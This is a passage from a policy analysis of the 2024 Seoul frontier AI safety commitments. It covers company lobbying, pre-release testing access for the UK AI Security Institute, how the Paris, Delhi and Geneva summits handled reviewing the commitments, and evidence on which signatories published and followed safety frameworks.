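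Anthropic offered to support SB 1047 if the legislature removed a proposed state office for frontier models and restricted the state's power to sue before any harm had occurred. Legislators made both changes, at least in large part, and Anthropic then concluded that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Elon Musk, who owned xAI, supported the bill. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024.

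Anthropic's request is the most relevant to Seoul because a company known for its concern about safety was asking for rules without a dedicated office to oversee them. Anthropic had reasons beyond convenience, since a new office with little expertise could have written bad rules and made them hard to change. The request came two months after the summit, so it is evidence only of Anthropic's general view of oversight. Lobbying had mixed results even where companies tried hard, and they failed to keep binding duties out of the European law.

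### Access to unreleased models

The British government tested whether the companies would accept outside checks before it negotiated the Seoul commitments. At the end of the Bletchley summit, Rishi Sunak announced a "historic agreement" for governments and companies to test models together before and after release. The UK government's *World leaders, top AI companies set out plan for safety testing* also quoted Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as saying that it was critical for governments to be able to "measure and monitor" AI models and that he looked forward to working closely with the new British institute. But Australia's deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, warned that voluntary commitments "will not be meaningful without more accountability".

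The agreed document was much vaguer than Sunak's account of it. In the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), the governments and companies "recognised the importance" of collaborating on tests. No company committed to giving the British institute a model by a certain date or a set number of weeks before release. Governments accepted a growing role in making sure that outsiders evaluated models "developed within their countries", which for most of the companies meant the United States.

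Disagreements followed within three months. The companies wanted to know how long the British tests would take and what would happen if the institute found a fault, according to *AI firms 'want clarity from UK over tests'* (Gale, 2024), which relayed a Financial Times report. People close to the companies pointed out that the firms had no legal duty to change or delay a product. Ian Hogarth, the institute's chair, replied that companies had "agreed that governments should test their models before they are released". A government spokesperson said testing was under way and developers should deal with any risks before launch.

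Politico reported that by April 2024 Google DeepMind had given the institute early access, but OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had not. According to the Center for AI Safety, Anthropic had released Claude 3, then the most powerful model available to the public, without allowing time for British testing. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, called testing before release "a nice idea but very difficult to implement". Meta said that, as an American company, it should only have to comply with American regulations. Unnamed sources at the laboratories worried that testing might leak trade secrets or delay releases.

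Clark's answer deserves some sympathy because the institute was a few months old, and developers often keep changing a model until shortly before release, which may leave outsiders little time with the final version. Meta's answer was an odd reply to a voluntary request, since nobody had invoked a British regulation. But it fit the Bletchley document, which gave each government the main role for models developed in its own country.

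Readers of the newsletter disputed whether the companies had broken a promise. One doubted that the reported commitment existed. Another collected the public statements and concluded that there had probably been a verbal agreement, which the companies violated in spirit, but no specific written commitment. This seems the most likely explanation, because none of the companies is reported to have denied making a promise when Politico asked, yet the UK AI Security Institute wrote in May 2024 only that they had agreed to "collaborate on safety evaluations".

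Access then improved. By the end of 2024 the UK AI Security Institute had tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before release and, with its American counterpart, OpenAI's o1, so some of the earlier trouble was probably practical. Later access is hard to trace because the government treats it as confidential. When asked in January 2026 whether OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta had submitted their latest models, the minister Kanishka Narayan declined to give a "running commentary", according to Parallel Parliament.

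A new dispute in September 2026 involved the American government as well as the companies. Anthropic released its restricted Mythos 5.1 model without first giving the British institute access, although comparable American organisations had it, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. Anthropic gave no public reason. The British government did not criticise the company and pointed out that the institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra the week before, according to IT Pro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*.

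Later that month the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with the British institute until American officials had tested them. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) reported an official's explanation: "Because they're American companies". Meta had made a similar argument in 2024. The administration dropped the request in October, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), which cited the Telegraph. A company willing to accept British testing might therefore have had to wait for its home government's permission, so a missed test is no longer good evidence of what the company wanted.

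### Why companies might resist a monitor

Trade secrets and speed are the companies' best-documented concerns, because people there raised both when Britain asked for access. An outside tester may learn how a model works before competitors do, and a company can lose its lead during a test that takes several weeks. The exceptions in paragraph VII of the Seoul text address secrecy. No provision on speed was needed, because no one has to approve a release.

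The lack of an agreed standard for judging a framework gave companies a more respectable reason to be cautious. OpenAI's praise for refining approaches as the science develops may have been sincere, but it also suited a company that wanted to remain free to revise its own limits.

Legal liability probably mattered too, though the evidence is indirect. If an official reviewer found that a company had ignored its own threshold, and the model later caused harm, an injured person could try to use that finding in court. A company that reviews itself has more control over what it puts in writing. The dispute over SB 1047 shows that developers took the prospect of lawsuits seriously, but not that anyone raised liability in the Seoul talks.

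A company that expects its rivals to cheat has a reason to avoid demanding promises, but also a reason to want someone to check on those rivals. Monitoring should appeal most to a company that intends to keep its promises and suspects that others won't, so it is wrong to assume that all sixteen signatories opposed it.

Most of these concerns are about access to unreleased models, which can expose secrets and delay a launch. They hardly apply to an annual form about published frameworks.

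### Did companies block oversight?

The strongest evidence that companies blocked oversight would be an early draft with a monitoring clause and a letter from a company asking the hosts to remove it. No such documents seem to be public. The companies' known preferences make such a request believable, but they don't prove that any company made one or that the hosts agreed to it.

Companies could also have influenced the text without lobbying. Politico reported on the missed tests less than a month before the Seoul summit. By then, British officials knew that several developers were hesitant about an arrangement they had welcomed in public. The officials may have left out stronger terms because they expected the companies to refuse them. If so, the companies' freedom to refuse weakened the text without leaving any correspondence as evidence.

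That is plausible, but Britain had committed itself to voluntary measures before the Seoul negotiations ended and had its own reasons for keeping the institute from acting as a regulator. The companies were also divided. Google DeepMind had given the institute access when others had not, and xAI's adviser and IBM both spoke favourably of regulation.

The companies' ability to refuse explains why the commitments lack compulsory testing and penalties better than it explains why they lack a reporting template. The same is true of most of the hosts' own reasons.

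Some observers think companies have used voluntary cooperation to avoid stricter rules. Hersey (2025), in *AI giants are shying from safety pledges and pushing voluntary model testing*, described OpenAI and Anthropic as building closer relationships with testing bodies, and saw the wider pattern as an attempt to prevent strict American and British rules. Companies may well have had this motive, but early access to a model is useful to testers whatever the company's reasons for granting it.

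### Calls for mandatory testing in 2026

Two years after Seoul, some company leaders were asking for far more oversight than the commitments contain. In June 2026, Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposed requiring frontier developers to publish regular risk reports and engage at least one qualified independent evaluator. Berkowitz (2026) reports in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that the four biggest laboratories all endorsed a slower pace of development within a nine-hour period that September.

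Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, set out five principles for American legislation in November:

- Companies would assess the risks whenever they begin training a frontier model or start using one internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
- Government agencies or licensed third parties would test the models, and the government could block a release or a training run.
- Evaluators would work inside each company with roughly the access of an employee.
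- A "speed limit", perhaps a waiting period before a much stronger model may help to improve its successors, would prevent AI from improving itself without human involvement.
- The law would moderate how fast capabilities advance across the industry.

Amodei wrote that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution", because "all it takes is the defection of one company" to endanger the public. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, reported that Anthropic had already adopted a 14-day wait before a new model could do research on improving later ones. It had also postponed training its next model from November to January to improve security and alignment, and had begun working with embedded evaluators, which a White House accord in September encouraged across the industry.

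Other companies made related appeals. OpenAI's leaders said laboratories should prove their safety measures before building more capable systems, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (2026), which summarised an Axios column.

None of this shows what the companies would have accepted in May 2024. By then their models had become much more powerful, and their leaders may have changed their minds. A chief executive can also consistently support a law and refuse a voluntary promise with a monitor, because only the law would bind competitors.

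Anthropic's lobbying in 2026 is a reason to read the public appeals alongside the proposed legal text. In October Politico obtained a draft bill that the company had shared with congressional offices. According to Bot Mutiny's summary, *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the bill would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage or killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Laboratories could pay their own evaluators if the payment didn't depend on the results. The bill would also override some state laws.

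Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, thought Anthropic's draft AI bill was weaker than a rival bill already before Congress and argued that it could make a dangerous release harder to stop than it is under existing law. Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, replied that the draft put the company's June framework into legislative language and left out some things the company would like to see in law. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, was unconvinced, arguing that a company that circulates a bill is telling legislators what it would settle for. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reported that Anthropic said it would revise the draft.

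Amodei's November principles were stronger. They would let the government block models that present an "unacceptable risk to the public", without the draft's requirement that the harm be imminent. The criticism may have changed Anthropic's position, or the company may always have wanted more than it thought Congress would pass.

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry shapes its own regulation to serve its interests. Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of large technology companies, had already raised this worry after Bletchley, when she praised the promise of testing but warned that it might further entrench "a handful of private actors". An audit costs a small developer a larger share of its income than it costs Google, and rules based on the leading companies' current practices can be hard for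 a newcomer to follow.

Lawfare noted that Anthropic's Dario Amodei has repeatedly asked lawmakers to spare smaller companies that are not working at the frontier. This answers part of the objection, but a well-funded newcomer could still reach the frontier and then face rules its competitors helped to write. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, supported regulation but did not want to leave its design to Anthropic and OpenAI.

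The charge of regulatory capture is more convincing against particular clauses than against outside testing itself. A company that wanted only to protect its position would have little reason to let the government block its models, but it would have an obvious reason to ask for evaluators it can choose and pay, and for a high threshold before anyone can act on their findings.

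## How the Paris summit and later summits reviewed the commitments

The next summit was the only scheduled check on the companies that signed in Seoul. France hosted it in February 2025 and had said beforehand that it would take stock of their promises. Participants say the summit instead focused on investment and the public benefits of AI, while discussion of the companies' safety frameworks was left to side events and hotel meeting rooms. The most detailed official discussion of the frameworks had taken place three months earlier, at a private conference in California.

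### The November 2024 conference

The British AI Safety Institute organised the conference with the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a non-profit research group. They invited about 100 people to the San Francisco Bay Area for 21 and 22 November 2024. In *UK to bring global AI developers together ahead of AI Action Summit*, the UK government promised that developers would set out their frameworks in detail, and called the event a moment for them to "take stock and share ideas".

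In their call for submissions, republished in the AI Security Institute's *Conference on frontier AI safety frameworks*, the organisers raised the questions a thorough review would need to ask, going through the Seoul commitments almost paragraph by paragraph. On paragraph II, they asked how companies define their risk thresholds, how anyone could validate them and who should set them. On paragraphs VII and VIII, they asked which information should go to the public, which to selected groups and which only to governments. The Seoul text leaves all of these questions open. But the organisers posed them as research topics for anyone to address and did not require each company to answer them about its own conduct. Signatories were "welcome" to present a current or draft framework, or part of one, for feedback.

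The main audience was staff putting the commitments into practice at the signatory companies, followed by researchers in related fields, according to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Response* (2024) to a freedom of information request. The department withheld invitees' names as personal data and did not list their employers, so outsiders could learn little about who took part. GovAI's *Annual Report 2024* (2025) counts 100 representatives of companies, universities and civil society, with presentations on 51 papers. It mentions "several areas of consensus" but does not say where any company fell short.

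Engineers at a private workshop of a hundred specialists can admit that a test doesn't work, which is harder in front of reporters, and companies can still improve half-finished frameworks. GovAI had also given some of the companies feedback on their drafts, so it was there to help them. But a company that had written nothing could skip the conference without anyone outside noticing. The conference was useful preparation for a review, and Paris was the obvious place to hold that review.

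### What people expected of Paris

Three weeks before the Paris summit, Dennis, Clifford and colleagues at GovAI published *What Success Looks Like for the French AI Action Summit*. They wanted to make the summit series "the definitive global forum for tracking progress" on the Seoul commitments. Companies would update participants on their frameworks at the summits, and regular public scrutiny would give them a reason to deliver. The researchers regarded the November conference as an extra checkpoint on the way.

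Their requests were modest. A new administration was about to take over in Washington, and they thought that locking in the existing promises might be more important than strengthening them, and that demanding too much could drive participants away. They also saw that the summit series was fragile. It had no regular schedule, settled scope or transparent way of choosing hosts, and nobody had yet announced who would hold the summit after Paris.

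GovAI had an interest in the outcome because it had helped to run the November conference. But the French organisers had themselves said they would review the promises. In July 2024 Anne Bouverot, President Emmanuel Macron's special envoy for the summit, told the Washington AI Network (2024), an American podcast, that France did not want further voluntary commitments but "should take stock of what has been agreed". Shortly before the event, the *Artificial Intelligence Action Summit Press Kit* also described the summit, under the heading of trusted AI, as an opportunity to take stock of the major AI companies' voluntary safety and security commitments.

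The plan had little visible follow-through. On 31 January, Bello (2025) listed the expected results of the Paris summit in *Context and Agenda for the 2025 AI Action Summit*, written for the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on AI risks. None of these results concerned what the companies had promised in Seoul. They included a foundation to provide open-source AI tools to developing countries, 35 "convergence challenges" to show what AI could do in fields such as health care, an agreement on AI's environmental impact, and the presentation of the *International AI Safety Report*.

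### The summit week

The week began on Friday 7 February, when the UK government added the last four signatories to its list. Its technology ministry did not respond when MLex asked for comment. The same day, the OECD launched a reporting form for the G7's separate code of conduct for AI developers. The OECD also spent two hours that morning discussing risk thresholds with the British institute at a university campus outside Paris, according to the OECD's *Thresholds for Frontier AI* (2025). This was an official side event, so France had not excluded the topic entirely.

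The main summit opened at the Grand Palais in Paris on 10 February. The press kit described a first day of conferences, round tables and presentations, "focused largely on solutions offered by artificial intelligence", and a second day for heads of state and government. Neither the kit nor the French foreign ministry's *AI Action Summit* (2025) lists a session where companies would report on their Seoul commitments. However, both give only an outline, and Maddyness' *Everything you need to know about the AI Action Summit* (2025) includes the risks of AI among the first day's topics, so somebody may have raised the commitments in a panel discussion.

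People who follow AI safety came away with the impression that the organisers had dropped the commitments. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher who attended, wrote in *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, a commentary for the British defence think tank RUSI, that participating organisations had "hastily organised" presentations of company safety frameworks offsite, in hotels around the city. The forecaster Peter Wildeford observed in *Ten Takes on the Paris AI Action Summit* that voluntary commitments had been a key theme at Bletchley and Seoul but were absent in Paris. Transformer's *The embarrassing failure of the Paris AI Summit* argued that Paris was supposed to build on the Seoul promises but "ignored them entirely".

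Other events that week also drew specialists away from the Grand Palais. On 9 February, the *Paris AI Security Forum 2025* (2025) included a talk on the difficulty of writing "if-then commitments", which are promises by a company to take a specific precaution if its model reaches a specific capability. According to an OECD list of events, an invitation-only meeting called AI Safety Connect planned a panel on safety at the leading laboratories for the same day. The people best able to question the companies could do so at these events, but without ministers present or an official record of the answers.

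The critics are not fully independent of one another. GovAI had recently invited Ó hÉigeartaigh to join its board, and all three writers wanted a summit about severe risks. But the claim about the hotels is specific, and the organisers could easily refute it if it were false. The French record is also consistent with it. Macron's speech closing the first day, *Déclaration de M. Emmanuel Macron, président de la République, sur l'intelligence artificielle* (2025), does not mention the Seoul commitments.

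The Paris summit's declaration did mention the Seoul commitments, so Transformer exaggerated slightly. In the text on the Canadian Prime Minister's website, the signatories commended the two earlier summits and wrote, "we note the voluntary commitments launched there". Leaders in Seoul had also used the verb "note" on the day the companies made their commitments. By the Paris summit nine months later, the deadline had just passed, and governments could have recorded which companies had met it.

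Britain did not sign the Paris declaration. Its government said the declaration lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not sufficiently address harder questions about national security. The United States also refused to sign. The declaration contained the summit's only sentence about the Seoul commitments, which means that neither Britain, which keeps the list of signatories, nor the United States, where most of them are based, endorsed that sentence.

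Executives who could have answered questions about the commitments were expected at the Paris summit. According to Maddyness, they included Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, Sundar Pichai of Google and Brad Smith of Microsoft. Arthur Mensch, the head of Mistral AI, was due to appear in the demonstrations before Macron's speech. Mistral had signed the commitments in Seoul, but Wildeford noted that its framework was "nowhere to be seen".

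Mistral's case shows a problem with leaving the review to the host. If a French official had read out a list of late companies in the Grand Palais, it would have had to include Mistral, the country's most celebrated AI start-up, on a day meant to attract investors. There is no evidence that the organisers avoided a review to protect Mistral, but any host with a signatory of its own would face that temptation, unlike an outside office with a fixed list.

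### Why France wanted a different summit

France had decided on a wider summit long before it began. In the July 2024 interview, Bouverot said that the word "safety" tends to focus people on risks and discourages them from taking the initiative. She chose "action" because, after two summits, the organisers had to show that they were "not just meeting to meet". She thought it was time to "stop just doing incremental voluntary commitments and move to concrete actions". Her main example was public-interest AI, which meant helping people in Africa, Latin America, South-East Asia and parts of Europe get computing power, data and practical training.

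According to the press kit, only seven countries were taking part in all the major international AI initiatives, and 119 were in none. France invited almost 100 countries and made India co-chair. Bouverot also doubted that talk of frontier models meant much to ordinary citizens, and thought they would rather hear how AI could help detect cancer or improve education. This was a reasonable judgement for a government that wanted public support for AI, and a summit on the safety procedures of sixteen companies would have offered little to most of the countries France invited.

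France also wanted investment. Macron announced 109 billion euros of private money for AI in France and told the audience that "you have to choose Europe and France for AI", which he said was exactly what the summit was about. The Carnegie Endowment (2024), an American think tank, had warned the previous July that France would need to convince other countries it was not simply protecting its own would-be AI champions. The closing speech did little to remove that suspicion, though attracting investors and widening access to AI are compatible aims.

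Some observers close to the event saw the change as practical. AI for Good's *AI Action Summit report*, from a United Nations programme, called the French approach to safety "more pragmatic" and described it as a preference for tools over rules. Justin Vaïsse runs the Paris Peace Forum, a French organisation that selected projects for the summit. He did not want to give up rules, and said in GZERO Media's *France's AI Action Summit maps a European vision for AI* (2025) that "we certainly have a right to regulate".

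The French organisers publicly acknowledged that the Seoul commitments lacked monitoring. When the podcast's host remarked that "voluntary" basically means no one is checking, Bouverot agreed that without checks, people have to take companies on trust. She proposed developing standards and having companies publish where they stand against them. In their press kit, the organisers also blamed loose accountability in AI on a "lack of competent control institutions".

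Standards take a long time to write, and in the meantime France had the staff to check whether each company had published a framework. The press kit describes a secretariat that organised the meeting, a steering committee that met five times, and five working groups with more than 700 participants. The group on trusted AI included around 30 companies and more than 20 governments. Any of these bodies could have asked each signatory for one page on its framework.

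However, they belonged to a single summit, and France decided what they worked on. A standing office for the whole series could have kept the companies' commitments on the agenda after Seoul and asked the new host to explain any decision to drop them. Britain could discuss thresholds at a side event, but it could not put the commitments on the programme at the Grand Palais.

The French presidency often compared the event to a COP, the annual United Nations climate conference, as RUSI's *We Need to Avert an AI Safety Winter* also noted. Paris did resemble a COP in its size and its many side events. But climate conferences, unlike the AI summits, have a permanent secretariat and a treaty that requires countries to report on their emissions, so the reporting continues even when a host prefers to focus on other topics.

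### The new administration in Washington

Donald Trump returned to the White House three weeks before the Paris summit. His vice-president, JD Vance, told the leaders there that he was "not here to talk about AI safety" and criticised countries that wanted burdensome regulation. Most of the signatories were American companies, and an official review in the plenary would have made them answer for their progress in front of a US delegation that had come to defend them.

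But Washington cannot have been the main cause, because France had already changed the summit's name and priorities by July 2024, when Bouverot said she did not know who would win the American election. The change of administration probably made it harder to restore the subject in the final weeks, and was partly why Dennis and colleagues had lowered their ambitions.

It is also unclear how much American pressure shaped the declaration. Ó hÉigeartaigh cites a report in The Times that the United States had insisted on a text without references to existential risk, AI's environmental impact or the United Nations. The published declaration refers to the United Nations, and its title contains "sustainable" and "the planet", so France evidently refused at least part of the request. Transformer had obtained a draft the week before and found the final version identical, so the only clause on voluntary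 commitments was in place before Vance spoke.

### Whether the deadline worked anyway

Yoshua Bengio, who chaired the *International AI Safety Report*, said the summit had missed an opportunity to take AI's major risks seriously, according to Axios' *"Don't miss out" replaces "doom is nigh" at Paris' AI summit* (2025). CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit* reports that Amodei, whose company had signed the Seoul commitments, also called it a "missed opportunity". Rebecca Finlay, who heads Partnership on AI, a non-profit that brings together companies, academics and civil society groups, was more positive. She told Axios that the right people were having the right conversations, even if the official outcomes brought no tangible progress.

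Wildeford, himself one of the critics, offers the best reply to them. He credited the summit with a strong role in getting companies to act, because Meta, Amazon, Microsoft and xAI all released safety frameworks as it approached. He saw this as voluntary commitments "continuing to work as designed". Some of these companies might have published a framework eventually, but so many were unlikely to finish at the same time without a common deadline.

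This is a good argument for setting deadlines, but a weaker defence of what France did with the summit. The companies had agreed to the date in Seoul, and most of those that met it published before they could know how little attention their frameworks would get. The date could prompt a company to publish, but it would take a review for anyone to judge the frameworks or ask Mistral for its missing one. Wildeford thought commitments work only if people care enough to shame companies into keeping them. After Paris, a company that had missed the deadline could reasonably expect the next host not to mention it.

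The critics disagreed about what to do next. Dennis and colleagues had wanted to build the review into the summits. Ó hÉigeartaigh, writing after Paris, thought it would be a mistake to steer the Indian summit back to the goals of Bletchley. He argued that combining extreme risks, economic growth and social harms in one event would confuse all three issues, and that safety needed separate channels with technical and security experts. A smaller forum would also be more acceptable to the Trump administration because it would concern only the most advanced models. His proposal would prevent a host from crowding safety out with other topics, but it would lose the audience of heads of government that made the Paris deadline matter to companies.

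### New Delhi and Geneva

India held the fourth summit in New Delhi in February 2026, the first in a country of the Global South. *Building Momentum*, published by Partnership on AI the following week, reports that the summit's declaration emphasised transparency, the use of data on how people use AI, and models that work in more languages. Partnership on AI named "standardized monitoring" as its first lesson from Delhi, but it was referring to monitoring AI's effects on users and societies, not checking whether companies have kept their promises.

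Signatories did take part in official discussions of this kind of monitoring. As part of the summit's programme, Partnership on AI held an event on tracking the effects of AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. The speakers included people from Microsoft and Google DeepMind, and Chris Meserole of the Frontier Model Forum gave the closing remarks.

Partnership on AI's account of the week in Delhi does not describe any review of the Seoul commitments. The post is short and mostly about the group's own work, so it could have left out an official review session. But the group also promised to track progress on the commitments from all past and future summits, because people had to be able to say what participants had agreed and "exactly where we stand on implementation". This promise is a stronger hint that no review took place, since the group would have had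 less reason to volunteer if governments had just done this work in Delhi.

The promise is welcome, and Partnership on AI's contacts in companies, governments and campaign groups would help it collect the information. But the post gives no date for a first report and no list of questions for the companies, which remain free to ignore them. It also doesn't explain what the organisation would do if it found that one of its own partners had broken a commitment. Between summits, the organisation plans to discuss progress at a United Nations AI conference in 2026 and in the new UN dialogue on AI governance.

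Partnership on AI said it would hold regular calls from spring 2026 to prepare recommendations for the Swiss hosts of the June 2027 Geneva summit. The summit will open more than two years after the companies' only deadline. The Swiss government can ask all twenty signatories to report before then, but as in Paris, the host alone will decide whether to ask.

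## How far reputation and peer pressure have made companies comply

No official body reviews the Seoul commitments, so companies' main reason to keep them is their reputation. Governments still accept this kind of arrangement. In September 2026, six developers signed a White House pledge on independent audits and internal controls, but the pledge is only "morally binding", as Duball reported in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*.

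Reputation seems to have worked best on the promises that were easier to keep. The number of signatories with a published safety framework rose from three to twelve around the time of the Paris summit. None of the other eight published one in the rest of 2025, and several leading companies have weakened their promises to stop development when a model becomes too dangerous.

### How reputational pressure works

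Public pressure changes a company's behaviour only if the company has made a promise clear enough to break, outsiders can see the breach, people the company depends on care about it, and their disapproval would hurt the company more than keeping the promise would.

Many of the Seoul commitments are unclear. The promise to publish a framework before the French summit is clear, but the promise to keep risks below set thresholds is not, because the company can revise the thresholds. Companies have a reason to prefer vague wording, since a precise promise is easier to use against them. DeepSeek and Alibaba never signed, so they can't be accused of breaking the commitments.

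Outsiders can notice when a document is missing, but they have trouble seeing what happens inside a company. If managers ignored a test result, probably only staff would know. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades nine developers on safety, relies mostly on public documents and a survey of the companies. Its researchers acknowledge that they cannot verify individual companies' claims and have to assume that official reports are true. They also criticise Meta for enforcing a non-disparagement agreement, a contract that bars someone from speaking badly of the company. Such contracts make it harder for outsiders to learn that a company has broken its commitments.

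Even a visible breach may not bother anyone who matters to the company. Customers might care more about a model's price and abilities than about its maker's safety framework, and a minister might be trying to attract the company's investment. xAI fell from a D to an F in the July 2026 index and, for the first time since the first edition, did not answer the survey. A company that worried about its grade would probably have answered. The Chinese developer Z.ai, formerly Zhipu.ai, did answer, although it also had a poor grade.

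For reputation to make a company comply, a bad one also has to hurt the company more than complying would. A few employees can write a framework in months, so even mild embarrassment may be enough to get one published. But a company that holds back a leading model could lose its lead over competitors, and a critical article is unlikely to outweigh that. Companies also get some of the benefit of a promise on the day they make it. Jimmy Pham of The Midas Project (2025), a group that tracks AI companies' promises, urged governments and campaigners to stop companies "profiting from the reputational benefits of safety promises" that they don't keep.

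The effect of reputation is hard to measure because compliance alone doesn't show why a company complied. A company may keep a promise because it fears a scandal, and that pressure leaves no public trace when it works. It may also keep the promise because customers want the same information or because it expects a law to require it.

Other companies could apply pressure more effectively than the public because they understand the tests and may hear about problems from staff who change jobs. Members of the Frontier Model Forum have agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities, so they could threaten to exclude a company that breaks its promises. The Forum announced in February 2026 that members had shared such information, but the Future of Life Institute notes that it didn't say which companies had taken part or what kinds of incident they had shared.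 Nuclear operators inspect one another's plants, but there is no public evidence that Forum members use their arrangement to discipline each other.

### How many companies have published a framework

METR, which has tracked the frameworks since 2024, found that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already had detailed policies before the Seoul summit. In later counts, the number of frameworks rose rapidly and then stopped growing.

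| Date | Signatories with a framework | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Before the Seoul summit, May 2024 | 3 of the original 16 | METR |
| March 2025 | 12 of 20 | METR |
| December 2025 | 12 of 20 | METR |
| June 2026 | 5 of the 7 signatories examined | Future of Life Institute |

The twelve are ten original signatories (Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, OpenAI and xAI) and two of the four that joined just before Paris (Magic and Nvidia). By this count, at most twelve of the twenty companies met the deadline. xAI is a debatable case because METR at first listed xAI's framework as a draft, and the company published a fuller version in August 2025.

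METR's list shows which companies have a framework, without endorsing its contents. The Midas Project applied a stricter test, comparing each company's work with what it had promised. Nine days after the Paris summit opened, it reported that most of the sixteen original signatories had not kept every part of the promise. It named Meta and xAI as well as Mistral, although Meta and xAI had both published something.

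The paper that reported eight missing frameworks in November 2025 is consistent with METR's count. Six of the eight companies had published nothing that METR could list: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu.ai. The other two are IBM and Samsung, whose documents METR does not count as frameworks for severe risks.

The most recent check, by the Future of Life Institute, covers only seven of the twenty signatories. The institute collected evidence up to 3 June 2026 and found that Mistral and Z.ai had still not published a framework, almost sixteen months after the deadline. Nobody appears to have published a newer count of all twenty.

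Publication stopped soon after the deadline. Nine companies published frameworks between the Seoul summit and March 2025, and none of the others did so in the following nine months. A November update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) also noted that companies had announced more than half of the frameworks that year. If reputational pressure had kept building after Paris, one would expect at least a few of the late companies to have published, especially since METR was listing them by name.

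The late companies may have had less to lose. None of the three Chinese signatories had published a framework, and a Chinese developer probably cares more about its regulators in Beijing than about a list compiled in California. Inflection AI was no longer a leading developer, because Microsoft had hired most of its staff in early 2024.

This explanation fits Mistral less well, because critics named it publicly within days of the deadline. The Future of Life Institute ranked it last of nine developers in July 2026, partly because Mistral's leaders "consistently" downplay the risks of advanced AI. Mistral's promise was clear and its breach was easy to see, so probably too few of its customers, investors or political supporters cared.

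Counts of companies that have published frameworks will be less useful as evidence about reputation from 2026 onwards. California has required large developers to publish a framework and comply with it since January 2026, so an American company that publishes one now may only be obeying the law.

### Publishing a framework and following it

Not every framework contains the thresholds and conditions for stopping that the companies promised in Seoul. In its December 2025 comparison, METR found that nine of the twelve frameworks had capability thresholds, nine had conditions for halting deployment and eight had conditions for halting development. Only six had all three: those of Anthropic, G42, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.

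By that measure, fewer than a third of the twenty signatories had published the core of what they promised. The comparison is also somewhat generous, because it counts any condition for stopping in a framework, however lax. The Future of Life Institute reported in July 2026 that four of those six companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI) had weakened or abandoned pledges to pause unilaterally.

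There is much less evidence on whether companies follow their frameworks. The institute recorded Anthropic and Meta as having "substantially implemented" theirs, which it defines as having most of the policies, processes and safeguards in operation. It listed OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI as still working on implementation two years after Seoul. Anthropic's entry is based on the company's own survey answer, not an independent check.

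Implementation is also a poor measure of a framework's quality, because a company can fully implement a framework that requires little of it. Meta's framework received a C-, while OpenAI's received a C+ even though OpenAI had not finished implementing it.

The institute's reviewers found weaknesses in how some companies decide whether to stop. OpenAI's leaders can overrule its Safety Advisory Group, which advises on severe risks. It is unclear which internal body at Google DeepMind could halt a release without senior executives' approval. xAI has no procedure that links crossing a threshold to a decision about release, so the reviewers consider its thresholds effectively non-binding.

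These judgements come from a campaign group that wants much stricter control of AI, though a panel of seven outside experts assigned the grades. The experts could give different weights to the evidence in each area, so a small difference between two grades means little. The finding that xAI lacks a procedure is more informative, because xAI could refute it by publishing one.

### How companies kept their White House pledges

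The most detailed study of whether AI companies keep voluntary promises covers eight earlier commitments, which fifteen companies made to the White House in 2023 on matters such as testing, security and public reporting. Apple joined them in July 2024.

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company had a programme to detect insider threats and whether it reported its models' limitations. A company earned a point if its own public documents showed it had done what the question described. Leaks, news reports, outside analysis and anything published after 31 December 2024 did not count.

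Two researchers scored all sixteen companies separately and agreed on 363 of the 480 answers, or about 76%. The whole team discussed the rest and attributed much of the disagreement to ambiguous wording in the commitments. The Seoul text may have the same problem. If two careful readers using the same rubric disagree on a quarter of the answers, a company and its critics will disagree on more.

The average score was 53.3%, which the preprint's abstract gives as 53% and the published version's as 54%. OpenAI had the highest score, at 83.3%, followed by Anthropic at 80%, Google at 76.7% and Microsoft at 73.3%. Apple had the lowest, at 13.3%, but had signed only five months before the cut-off date.

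Companies did worst on protecting their model weights, with eleven of the sixteen scoring zero. The paper's abstract gives an average of 17%, but its results section gives 22.9%. The company scores fit the lower figure. Three companies earned two of the three available points and the other two earned at most one each, which makes at most eight points out of a possible 48, or about 17%.

Companies scored highest, with an average of 92.2%, on marking AI-generated sound and images so that people can identify them. Many got these points automatically because they did not make audio or image models. The eight that did make them averaged 83.9%.

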